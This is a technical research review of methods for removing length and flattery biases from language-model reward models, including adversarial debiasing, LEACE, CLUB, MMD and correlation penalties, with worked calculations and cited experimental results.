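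The proof has two halves. If the class means are equal, a linear predictor gives the same output at each of them. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss within a class is at least its loss at that class's mean, so it can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, starting from the best constant guess and adding a small weight along the difference between the means lowers the cross-entropy loss.

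A linear reward head computes r = θ·h + c from the hidden states h. For a length label b,

Cov(r, b) = θ·Cov(h, b)

If the hidden states linearly guard length, the covariance between the reward and length is zero for all head weights θ. Retraining the head therefore can't bring the correlation back with larger weights, as it can when training has only shrunk the unit that stores length. The mean hidden states for long and short responses must be exactly equal, though, because a head can magnify a small difference in means if the unit's overall variance is also small. The result also holds when length is a token count instead of a yes-or-no label, if the adversary's loss is squared error.

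LEACE is a formula that edits hidden states to meet this condition. It rescales them so that every direction has equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For a two-class attribute it removes a single direction, and no linear edit that achieves guardedness changes the hidden states less on average. So if the adversary is linear, developers who only want to edit finished hidden states don't need adversarial training. On vectors from BERT, an older language model, LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance. RLACE, which trains its edit against an adversary in gradient steps, came close but took about 100 times as long.

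That experiment also shows that giving two groups equal means doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat them equally. The vectors represented short biographies, and a linear classifier used them to predict each person's profession. LEACE cut the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Although men and women had the same mean overall, their means could still differ within each profession.

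### Where the guarantee stops

Linear guardedness holds only on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four vision models' vectors for photographs of faces. The paper measured how often a classifier ranked a face with some attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, depending on the vision model. A small nonlinear network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

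The small linear leak comes partly from estimating means with limited data. He et al. show that the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the ratio of hidden units to examples. For a reward model with 4,096 hidden units and 80,000 pairs, that ratio is about 0.05, so by the same reasoning the best linear probe could still explain about 5% of the variance in an evenly split length label on new pairs. This leak would affect the score only if the head used the probe's direction.

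The large nonlinear leak matters more for choosing an adversary. Nobody had trained these vision models to hide anything, so the nonlinear traces were already there, and removing the linear ones left them in place. Shao, Ziser and Cohen found the same in word vectors in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022). Removing two directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender associations from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers still succeeded after 30 directions were removed.

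Shao and colleagues extended their method to two families of nonlinear classifier. Accuracy fell to 50.2% for one family and 44.5% for the other. On balanced data, 44.5% is as informative as 55.5%, because anyone can reverse the predictions. Each version guards only against the family it was designed for, and Belrose and colleagues note that such erasers transfer poorly to other families. They add that, in the worst case, hidden states could store an attribute in an encrypted form that no practical adversary could read.

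It is an open question whether training against a linear adversary pushes an encoder to store information nonlinearly. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), raising the adversarial weight λ made gender and accent harder for linear probes to recover from voice representations, but nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information. This is consistent with a shift to nonlinear storage, but the same pattern would appear if training had removed only the linear traces and added no nonlinear ones. The debiasing also made speaker verification less accurate, with the error rate rising from 23.8% at λ = 0.2 to 29.2% at λ = 0.5.

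Even when hidden states are guarded against a linear adversary, the outputs of a classifier that uses them can reveal the attribute. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove under some assumptions that a linear classifier with two possible answers can't reveal more about the attribute than a linear adversary could learn directly. This guarantee fails when there are more answers. In the exclusive-or example, a four-way classifier can identify which corner a response is in, and the corner determines its length. On real biographies, classifiers built to expose gender recovered it almost perfectly with four to eight classes. A reward model with one linear score avoids this problem, but one whose head assigns probabilities to several rating levels may not.

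### Zero correlation, and long answers still win

A single linear score can favour long answers in another way. Suppose the scores of short responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and those of long responses with mean 0 and variance 4. The correlation between length and score is zero. Yet the best of 8 short responses scores 1.42 on average, and the best of 8 long ones scores 2.85. If half of all responses are long, the example gives these results:

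| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of length and score | 0 |
| Linear adversary's improvement over guessing, in cross-entropy | None |
| Accuracy of the best single threshold on the score | 58% |
| Accuracy of the best possible adversary | 66% |
| Share of long responses selected by best-of-8 | 71% |
| Share of long responses selected by best-of-100 | 99% |

The best possible adversary classifies a response as long when its score is far from zero in either direction. It is wrong a third of the time, yet best-of-100 almost always selects a long response, because selection depends only on the highest scores. FiMi-RM's second network would not detect this pattern, because it detects differences in the average score at each length.

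The LEACE theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy isn't one, so the threshold's 58% doesn't contradict it. Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness by accuracy, which does make the problem detectable. They prove that if no linear classifier beats 50% by more than ε on balanced data, the share of responses that pass any linear threshold differs between the groups by at most 2ε. In this example ε is 8 points, and at the best threshold the shares differ by 16 points, the maximum allowed. Developers using a linear adversary should therefore report its accuracy at the best threshold as well as its loss.

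Subtracting one response from the other, as DIR does, can hide unequal spread from an adversary of any strength. Suppose the scores of long and short responses are independent and have the same mean, with variance 4 for long responses and 1 for short ones. The difference between a long and a short response then has mean 0 and variance 5 whichever comes first, so the adversary can't use it to tell which is longer. The same holds for hidden states with equal means and symmetric distributions. Comparing pairs of similar length would reveal the unequal spread, because the difference has variance 8 for two long responses and 2 for two short ones.

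A wider spread of scores among long answers can reflect real differences in quality rather than bias, since a long answer has more room to be very good or very bad. Human ratings of the highest-scoring long answers would show whether they deserve their scores.

### Wider adversaries and ensembles

In the most detailed test, Elazar and Goldberg's study of tweets, making the adversary larger had little effect. They varied the width of the adversary's hidden layer from 300 to 8,000 units while keeping the fresh probe at 300. They also trained ensembles of adversaries with different random initial weights. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy in percentage points above 50%. In the skewed data, race predicted sentiment.

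| Adversary during training | Race | Race, skewed data | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, 300 units | 6.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 1,000 units | 7.1 | 18.4 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| One, 8,000 units | 7.1 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Two, 300 units each | 7.4 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Five, 300 units each | 4.8 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Widening the adversary helped with gender, had no consistent effect on age, and never helped with race. On the skewed data, which most resemble preference data, all five wider adversaries left more leakage than the 300-unit one. But the 300-unit result could be a lucky run, because slightly changing λ at the same width gave leakage of 15.5 and 18.2.

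The adversary's width was probably the wrong thing to change, since a fresh probe with only 300 units still recovered the attributes. Extra units don't help an adversary keep up with a changing encoder.

Five adversaries did better than one in every column, although two often did worse. An ensemble may help because a change in the encoder that fools one adversary's current weights need not fool another's. The ensemble also put more pressure on the encoder, because Elazar and Goldberg summed the adversaries' losses instead of averaging them. Pressure alone can't explain the result, because a single adversary with λ = 5 reduced the sentiment classifier to guessing. With ten adversaries, the model couldn't learn the main task at all.

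Adversaries in an ensemble tend to learn the same thing. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty that makes the adversaries' hidden layers orthogonal, so that each adversary has to find different evidence. They tested this on tweets in which the writer's dialect predicted sentiment, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Adversary during training | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Dialect from hidden states (%) | Dialect from output (%) | Gap in true positive rate (points) |
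|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 85.6 | 70.1 | 31.8 |
| One | 74.3 | 84.3 | 61.5 | 13.0 |
| Ensemble | 74.1 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 12.0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |

The diverse ensemble had the smallest gap between dialect groups and varied less between runs than the ordinary ensemble. Its output leakage was lower than a single adversary's, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Using more than three adversaries added little.

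The hidden states hardly changed under any of these methods. Han and colleagues measured leakage with a linear classifier, while each adversary had three layers, so again the adversaries were complex enough to find the information. They attribute the small change partly to their frozen pretrained encoder, since they trained only two layers on top of it. The adversaries also learned at a tenth of the main network's rate, the reverse of DIR's arrangement. Even so, the output revealed much less about dialect than before, which is the more useful result for a reward model whose head won't change.

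Newer studies tend to vary the probe or λ but not the adversary's size. Parikh and colleagues used census data to probe representations that have a certified limit on any adversary's accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The limit is (1 + TV)/2, where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups' distributions are. The limit was 0.55, and one adversary's accuracy was also 0.55 after rounding. On a separate measure, the ranking measure He and colleagues used, logistic regression scored 0.56 and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.58. So a stronger probe gains little when a method matches whole distributions and not just means.

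### An encoder that is too flexible

Strengthening the encoder creates the opposite problem, because a strong encoder can defeat even a perfect adversary without learning anything useful. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* about image classifiers that have labels for one collection of images and must work on another.

Suppose the labelled and unlabelled collections are each half cats and half dogs, and no image appears in both. An unlimited encoder can map the labelled cats and the unlabelled dogs to one point, and the labelled dogs and the unlabelled cats to another. The adversary then can't tell the collections apart, but the classifier is right on every labelled image and wrong on every unlabelled one.

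Shu and colleagues looked for signs of this in a network that learned from labelled handwritten digits and had to read house numbers. They attached the adversary at different depths, which changed how many layers belonged to the encoder. Then they trained a logistic regression to separate the two collections, which gave a lower bound on the divergence between them (the maximum is 0.69). The table omits two depths at which training was unstable.

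| Layers from adversary to output | Divergence, at least | Handwritten digits (%) | House numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2 | 60.3 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6 | 35.0 |

With a larger encoder, the divergence nearly vanished and accuracy on handwritten digits stayed high, but accuracy on house numbers fell below the 40.9% reported without an adversary. This fits the argument, but logistic regression detects only linear differences, so a nonlinear probe might still have separated the collections easily. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, and that adversarial training often works with ordinary networks.

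The argument is weaker for reward models, because preference labels cover both long and short responses. An encoder that grouped good short answers with bad long ones would rank pairs of long answers backwards, and the preference loss would penalise it. The danger returns if developers also train the adversary on unlabelled responses, such as samples from a policy.

A milder version of this problem can occur even when all the data is labeled. In Parikh and colleagues' census data, probes scored at most 0.58 on the group attribute overall, but up to 0.85 among people with the same outcome. If an outcome is more common in one group than in the other, matching the groups' representations overall forces some people with different outcomes to share a representation.

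### One score instead of thousands of hidden units

The task is much easier for an adversary that reads only the score. Zhang and colleagues observed that when the output and the attribute are both discrete, a very simple adversary seems to suffice, however complex the predictor. They left the continuous case open. With two outputs and two groups, for example, the best adversary consists of just two probabilities.

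A reward is continuous, so the best adversary is a curve that gives the probability of a long response at each score. Developers can estimate this curve with a histogram. If they sort 10,000 scored responses into 20 equal groups, each group's share of long responses has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A histogram would not work for 4,096 hidden units, because even splitting each one into "high" and "low" would create 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ groups.

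This adversary's loss is nearly the lowest that any predictor could achieve, so when it can't predict length from the score better than guessing, the score carries almost no information about length. Developers can also refit the adversary's curve from scratch as often as they like, because fitting needs only stored scores and lengths. They should first subtract each prompt's arbitrary baseline from the scores.

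Such an adversary checks only the score from one head, so it can't protect against a change of head. A linear adversary on the hidden states protects every linear head, but only against correlation. Using both would cover more cases than either alone, though nobody seems to have tried this on a reward model.

Adding noise to the score can also defeat an adversary that reads the score. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* warns that too much weight on the adversary may produce inaccurate, idiosyncratic outputs, and that a coin flip would meet its bias constraint. In the toy model with w = 0.5 and σ² = 1, adding independent noise of variance 1 to the score reduces the share of length variance explained by a linear probe from 20% to 11%, but the head's weight on length stays the same. With the noise, best-of-100 raises length by 0.84 standard deviations instead of 1.12, but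 raises quality by only 1.67 instead of 2.24.

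## How does the choice of loss change what is removed?

The debiasing loss affects how much of a shortcut survives, even when the adversary is strong and training converges. With some losses, the gradient that works against the shortcut shrinks before the shortcut is gone. Others reach their optimum while the reward model's score still favours long answers. Nobody appears to have trained the same reward model several times while changing only this loss, so the comparison rests on calculations and on systems that also differ in other ways.

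Reversed cross-entropy, the usual gradient-reversal objective, trains the encoder to raise the adversary's error. A confusion loss trains the encoder to make the adversary give every label the same probability, and an entropy loss does almost the same by making the adversary's output as uncertain as possible. DIR uses CLUB, an estimate of mutual information. Correlation penalties and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, can work directly on scores without an adversary.

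| Loss | What reaching its target proves | Push as the weight on length nears zero | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | This adversary can't beat guessing | Fades in proportion | The encoder overshoots when the adversary lags |
| Confusion or entropy | This adversary is unsure | Fades much faster | It shrinks quality along with length |
| Absolute correlation | Score and length have no straight-line relation | Stays at full strength | It jitters and misses other kinds of dependence |
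| CLUB | Independence, if the estimator is exact | Fades in proportion | It falls below the true information when the estimator lags |
| MMD | Scores have the same distribution in every length group | Fades in proportion | It depends on kernel width and on having enough responses per group |

### Why the encoder should aim for chance

The encoder's loss should push the adversary's accuracy toward chance rather than maximize its error. Suppose half of all responses are long, so chance is 50%, and an adversary classifies responses as long or short with 30% accuracy. Inverting its answers would give 70% accuracy, so the hidden states still carry at least 0.12 bits of information about length.

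The next table is a calculation for an adversary that always gives its guess a probability of 0.9.

| Adversary's accuracy | Information about length, at least (bits) | Adversary's cross-entropy | CLUB estimate | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 1.64 | −0.44 | 1.20 |
| 0% | 1 | 2.30 | −1.10 | 1.20 |

Reversed cross-entropy trains the encoder to raise the adversary's cross-entropy. The encoder therefore scores better when the adversary's accuracy is 30% than when it is 50%, and best at 0%, where the hidden states reveal length completely. CLUB has the same flaw, because the encoder is trained to lower the mutual information estimate and can push it below zero.

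The flaw appears only when the adversary lags behind the encoder. A fully adapted adversary would reverse any answers that were consistently wrong, so its cross-entropy could never exceed 0.69, the value for guessing, and maximising its error would be the same as aiming for chance. In practice the adversary lags, and the overshoot contributes to the cycling described earlier. Capping the encoder's reward at a cross-entropy of 0.69 isn't a reliable fix, because the overconfident adversary in the table would reach that value while still 73% accurate.

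A confusion loss removes the incentive to overshoot. If p is the probability that the adversary gives to "long", the loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The encoder's loss is lowest at p = ½ and doesn't depend on the true label, so the encoder can lower it only by making the adversary less confident, not by making a confident adversary wrong.

But shrinking the whole score may be the easiest way to do that. Suppose the score is q + 0.1ℓ, where ℓ is +1 for long responses and −1 for short ones, and quality q has variance 1. A logistic regression predicts length from the score, and its weights stay fixed while the reward model takes a step. With λ = 1, the losses push on the two weights in the score as follows.

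| Loss | Push on the weight of length | Push on the weight of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | 0.10 down | 0.01 up |
| CLUB | 0.10 down | None |
| Confusion or entropy | 0.001 down | 0.01 down |

The adversary's predictions become uncertain when the score is close to zero, and most of the score's variance comes from quality. The confusion loss therefore pushes the weight on quality toward zero ten times as strongly as the weight on length. Reversed cross-entropy slightly increases the weight on quality, because variation in quality makes length harder to predict. The preference loss would counteract the shrinking caused by the confusion loss, but the confusion loss would still be about 100 times weaker than reversed cross-entropy at reducing a small length bias.

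### How the shape of the penalty sets what remains

The preference loss keeps pushing the shortcut back into the score, so how much remains depends on how strongly the debiasing loss pushes back when the shortcut's weight is near zero. We can calculate this in the toy model, where the score is q + wℓ, quality q has variance σ² and length ℓ has variance 1. Suppose the preference loss pushes w upward with a constant slope g. When all scores are equal, g is 0.1 if chosen responses are on average 0.2 standard deviations longer than rejected ones.

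A fully adapted linear adversary with squared error gives the reward model a penalty equal to the explained variance, w²/(w² + σ²). Its slope is

2wσ²/(w² + σ²)²

At w = 0 the slope is zero, so nothing opposes the pull there. The weight rises until λ times the slope equals g, which for small w happens at about

w = gσ²/(2λ)

With g = 0.1, σ = 1 and λ = 1, the remaining weight is 0.05. Length then explains only 0.25% of the variance in the score, but best-of-100 sampling still selects responses 0.13 standard deviations longer than average.

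When σ = 1, the slope also has a maximum of about 0.65, at w = 0.58. If λ is below about 0.15, the penalty can't balance a constant pull of 0.1 at any value of w. Real preference losses pull less as w grows, so w would eventually settle, but much of the original bias would remain.

An absolute-correlation penalty behaves differently, although it measures the same thing. In the toy model, the correlation is w/√(w² + σ²), and its absolute value is the square root of the explained variance. This absolute value has a kink at w = 0, where its slope jumps from −1/σ to 1/σ, so the penalty can hold w at zero once λ exceeds gσ, which is 0.1 in this example.

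| λ | Weight left by explained variance | Length selected by best-of-100 | Weight left by absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Keeps growing | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 |

The table assumes that w starts near zero. The correlation penalty gets weaker as w grows, and at λ = 0.12 it can bring w back only if w is below about 0.36. This matters for methods such as FiMi-RM, which starts debiasing from a reward model whose length bias is already at full strength.

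The kink also causes jitter. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, each step lowers w by about 0.09 when it is positive and raises it by about 0.11 when it is negative. The weight keeps jumping across zero and often lands further from zero than 0.05, where the smooth penalty leaves it. A smaller learning rate shrinks the jumps in proportion.

Sampling noise also smooths the kink. In a batch of 128 responses, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.09 when the true correlation is zero, so its sign is close to random when w is small. The upward and downward pushes on w partly cancel, and by the same calculation w would average about 0.01 instead of exactly zero.

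### ODIN and the limits of zero correlation

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied an absolute-correlation penalty to a reward model before any of the four adversarial systems appeared. The reward model has two linear heads on the same hidden states, one for quality and one for length, and the preference loss uses the sum of their scores. A second loss lowers the absolute correlation between the quality score and token count, and raises the correlation between the length score and token count. After training, developers discard the length head and optimise the policy against the quality head.

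A third term pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards orthogonality. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both this term and the correlation penalty, so the method normalises the heads' weights to prevent this degenerate solution.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, about 22,000 preference pairs and batches of 128. The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03 on test data, and a rank correlation fell from 0.422 with ordinary training to 0.008. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.2%.

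The quality head still mostly chose the longer response. It agreed with people in 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response but only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so the quality head chose it in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%. A reward model with 70% accuracy in both groups would have chosen the longer response in only 56%.

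How can a score with almost no correlation with length still favour the longer response in most pairs? One explanation is that the penalty mixes responses to different prompts. Write a response's length as m + d, where m is the typical length for its prompt and d is the response's deviation from it. Suppose m and d are independent, each with variance 1, and the score is

q + w(d − m)

If quality is independent of both, the covariance with length is w − w = 0, so the penalty vanishes. But the two responses in a pair share the same m, so the model favours the longer one as strongly as if its score were q + wd. The −wm term also leaves the preference loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n would therefore exploit the whole length bias.

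Nobody has tested whether ODIN's reward model learned this loophole. Measuring the correlation separately within each prompt would show whether it did. A curved but steadily rising relation between length and score is a less likely explanation, because the rank correlation would have detected it.

The same loophole exists for any loss that compares single responses across prompts, including FiMi-RM's correlation with a fitted length curve. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before computing the penalty would close it. DIR largely avoids it by subtracting one response's hidden states from the other's.

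GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. Policies trained on ODIN's quality head scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model at every average length above about 210 tokens, even though the ordinary reward model had extra tuning, including reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers when average lengths were similar. Removing part of the bias was therefore useful, but the near-zero correlation made the removal look more complete than it was.

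### When CLUB is an upper bound

*CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) argues that lower bounds on mutual information, such as the one an adversary's loss gives, are unsuitable for minimising it. Reducing an upper bound to zero would guarantee that no information remains.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the CLUB estimate is an upper bound on mutual information when it uses the correct probability of each label given the hidden states, and that it equals the mutual information only when the labels and hidden states are independent. The bound is loose when the mutual information is high. For example, if a label is evenly split and its correct probability given the hidden states is always 0.9 or 0.1, the estimate is 0.88 nats and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. Near independence, the estimate is about twice the mutual information.

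DIR, like most applications, has to learn the probabilities with a classifier. The guarantee then becomes conditional. Write p(H,b) for the true joint distribution of hidden states and labels, p(H)p(b) for the distribution they would have if they were independent, and q(H,b) for the joint distribution that the classifier implies. Rearranging the definitions gives

CLUB estimate − I(H;b) = KL(p(H)p(b) ‖ q(H,b)) − KL(p(H,b) ‖ q(H,b))

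The estimate is an upper bound exactly when the classifier's distribution is at least as close to the true distribution as to one in which the variables are independent, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If it is closer to the independent distribution, Cheng and colleagues show that the error is still smaller than ε, an upper limit on the divergence between the correct label probabilities and the classifier's. A well-trained classifier therefore gives either an upper bound or an accurate estimate.

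A lagging classifier gives neither. In the earlier example of a confident adversary with 30% accuracy, the estimate is −0.44 nats, although the hidden states carry at least 0.08 nats of information. Li and colleagues state in an appendix that the upper bound holds for any classifier, which contradicts the condition in the original theorem. They prove the bound for the correct probabilities and then substitute the learned ones.

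The original algorithm updates the classifier on every batch because each encoder update changes the probabilities the classifier has to learn. One update per batch may not be enough. To check, developers could freeze the encoder, train the classifier until its loss on new examples stops improving, and recompute the estimate before relying on it. A large increase in the estimate would mean the classifier had been lagging behind the encoder.

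The paper's simulations don't test this problem because their data did not change in response to the estimator, as an encoder's output would. They used pairs of 20-dimensional variables and trained each estimator on 4,000 batches at each level of true mutual information. CLUB's estimates were mostly above the true value and had the lowest bias of the methods shown.

In a more practical test, Cheng and colleagues trained image classifiers to separate what an image shows from the collection it came from. On digits with unfamiliar backgrounds, the version with CLUB was 93.7% accurate, while versions with three lower-bound estimators were 83.3% to 88.4% accurate. But two other upper-bound estimators reached only about 76%, so being an upper bound can't by itself explain CLUB's advantage. The test measured accuracy on new images and did not measure how much a fresh probe could recover.

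### Matching whole distributions with MMD

MMD can detect differences that correlation misses. It is the largest difference between two groups' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. A kernel, which measures how similar two values are, defines the family. In the earlier example, long and short responses have the same average score but variances of 4 and 1. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 works out to 0.094.

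The kernel's width matters a great deal. At a width of 10, the squared MMD in the same example falls to 0.0006, because a wide kernel responds mainly to differences in the average. A narrow kernel has the opposite weakness when the groups are far apart. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by δ, a kernel of width 1 gives

squared MMD = 1.15 × (1 − e^(−δ²/6))

The slope of squared MMD in δ is zero when the means are equal, rises to a maximum of about 0.40, and falls to 0.006 when the means differ by 6. Like explained variance, squared MMD therefore allows a small bias to remain. It also provides almost no gradient for reducing a very large one.

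Wang and colleagues used this penalty on reward models built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They divided responses into bins by the value of the shortcut, such as length, and added up the MMD between the score distributions of every pair of bins. The unconditional version compares all responses in each bin, while the conditional version makes separate comparisons for chosen and rejected responses.

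The length experiments used 10, 20 and 30 bins with batches of 128 pairs. With 30 bins, each bin gets only eight or nine responses per batch on average, and the conditional version halves that, so each comparison is noisy. Scores can also still vary with length within a bin. Using more bins reduces this variation but increases the noise.

The penalty worked best against the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." Wang and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

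These figures may overstate the improvement, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the policy used the phrase equally often on every prompt, 19.78% would mean that about 97% of responses contained it. The rate probably varies between prompts, so the true average could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published figure.

The results for sentiment classification were mixed. Wang and colleagues used reviews in which a topic, such as food or acting, predicted whether the review was positive. The table gives the final policies' accuracy on reviews that mention the topic, averaged over the three topics in each dataset.

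| Reviews | Ordinary (%) | Conditional MMD (%) | Unconditional MMD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 57.6 | 88.0 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 | 82.4 | 65.3 |

The conditional version reduced the measured topic bias more on IMDB, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points. On the shoe reviews, it was more accurate than the unconditional version. The penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 for the conditional version and from 0.5 to 3 for the unconditional one, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

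*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) retested the MMD method on much smaller reward models, made by training small networks on top of BERT, and found only modest gains. Ng and colleagues varied how often the shortcut agreed with the correct answer in the test data and recorded each method's worst accuracy. The MMD method raised this worst accuracy from 47% to 54% for flattery and from 31% to 34% for topic bias, while random scores got 49%. Ng and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which reached 63% and 60%. Results from models this small also may not carry over to an 8-billion-parameter model.

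Li and colleagues, who developed the competing method DIR, argue that MMD is too restrictive and can merge the scores of groups that really differ. They did not test this claim, noting that the MMD method's code was not public. They also describe the method as matching the scores of chosen and rejected responses, which would erase the preference signal, but Wang and colleagues match scores across bins of the shortcut instead.

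The unconditional version can still cause a milder form of the problem. In the flattery data, 80% of the responses with the phrase are chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. If chosen responses deserve to score 1 point higher on average than rejected ones, an unbiased score would average 0.6 points higher for responses with the phrase. The unconditional penalty would count this gap as bias. The reward model could reduce the penalty by scoring the phrase negatively, or by distinguishing less between good and bad answers. The conditional version wouldn't penalise the unbiased score if the phrase is unrelated to quality among chosen responses and among rejected ones.

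## When does debiasing destroy the preference signal?

Debiasing can destroy the preference signal in two ways. Training can fail because the encoder learns an easier way to defeat the adversary than dropping the shortcut. Training can also work as intended but make the model independent of something that people have good reason to value. Direct evidence comes from DIR, CausalRM and FiMi-RM. The main theorem and the clearest test of a large adversarial weight come from fairness research on classifiers.

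### What collapse looks like in training curves

The preference loss alone doesn't show which kind of collapse is under way. The patterns below follow from the definitions of the losses, and no published study seems to plot all of these curves for a reward model. They assume that an adversary that is only guessing has a loss of 0.69.

| What goes wrong | Preference loss | Accuracy on pairs | Spread of scores for one prompt | Adversary's loss |
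|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states become constant | Returns to 0.69 | 50% | Zero | 0.69 |
| Score differences shrink | Drifts towards 0.69 | Unchanged | Falls | Rises, then falls as the adversary rescales its weights |
| Quality goes along with the shortcut | Rises, then levels off | Falls, even on pairs of equal length | Can look normal | Near 0.69 |
| The encoder outruns the adversary | Rises | Falls | Can look normal | Far above 0.69 |

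If every response has the same hidden state, neither the adversary nor the reward head can do better than chance. Every comparison is then a tie, so software that counts only strict wins will report an accuracy of 0%, not 50%. This collapse is never the best solution when the encoder could store quality that is unrelated to length, but training can be slow to leave it. Suppose the encoder multiplies quality by u and the head multiplies the result by v. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so they recover slowly if both are tiny and not at all if both are zero.

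Equal scores can also come from faulty data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs in a widely used preference dataset had identical responses because truncation cut off the text before the end of the prompt. Any reward model gives both responses in such a pair the same score, so developers should remove these pairs before checking for collapse.

Score differences can often shrink without harm. A reward model that is right on 80% of pairs and always separates the two scores by 1.39 has a loss of 0.50. Dividing every score by ten raises the loss to 0.65 but doesn't change accuracy or best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on the scale because it balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so smaller scores mean less optimisation. Normalising the rewards, as Yang and colleagues do when they train policies,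 undoes a uniform shrinkage. But rounding can permanently erase small differences. In the 16-bit bfloat format, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so two scores near 10 that differ by 0.01 will usually round to the same value.

Loss of information about quality is the hardest form to spot, because removing a useful shortcut also lowers accuracy. When the shortcut is length, pairs of equally long responses can distinguish the two, since length can't help on those pairs. If accuracy falls there, the reward model has lost something other than length.

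### The minimum cost of independence

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the shortcut predicts preference. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when a classifier's predictions are independent of group membership, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the gap in their base rates (the share of each group with a positive label).

To apply this to preference data, put the two responses of each pair in random order, and suppose the longer one wins 58% of the time, as in FiMi-RM's test set. The label is "people preferred the first response". Its base rate is 0.58 when the first response is longer and 0.42 when the second is longer, a gap of 0.16. The proof takes three steps:

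1. A reward model whose choice is independent of length picks the first response at the same rate, p, in both groups.
2. In each group, the error rate is at least the distance between p and the base rate, because a mismatch in the totals requires at least that many wrong choices.
3. The distances from p to 0.58 and from p to 0.42 sum to at least 0.16, whatever p is.

Random order makes the groups equally common, so the average error is at least 8% and accuracy is at most 92%. A model would reach this limit if it disagreed with people on 8 of every 58 pairs in which they preferred the longer response, and agreed with them on all other pairs.

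The stronger the shortcut, the more errors debiasing forces the reward model to make. The minimum average error is 16% in ODIN's test data, where the longer response won 66% of the time, and 30% in the flattery data of Wang and colleagues, where the planted phrase was split 80–20. A reward model that scored only correctness would violate independence on those flattery training pairs, and enforcing independence would make it get 30% of them wrong.

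Zhao and Gordon also cover hidden states that still reveal which response is longer. The bound then falls by the total variation distance between the groups' hidden states. If people prefer the longer response in 58% of pairs and the best possible adversary is 54% accurate, the minimum average error is 4%. At 58% accuracy the bound is zero, because an adversary could reach 58% just by seeing which response people preferred and guessing that it was the longer one.

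Reward models with an accuracy near 70% are far from the 92% limit. Such a model could choose the longer response half the time by being right in 67% of the pairs where the longer response won and 74% of those where the shorter one won. But making choices independent of length can still lower accuracy at this level, because human labels are noisy. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of raters would agree on the better response. The best possible reward model is then 75% accurate and picks the longer response 66% of the time. To make it pick the longer one only half the time, we would have to reverse its choice in 16% of pairs. Each reversal lowers the chance of matching a rater's label from 75% to 25%, so overall accuracy falls to 67%.

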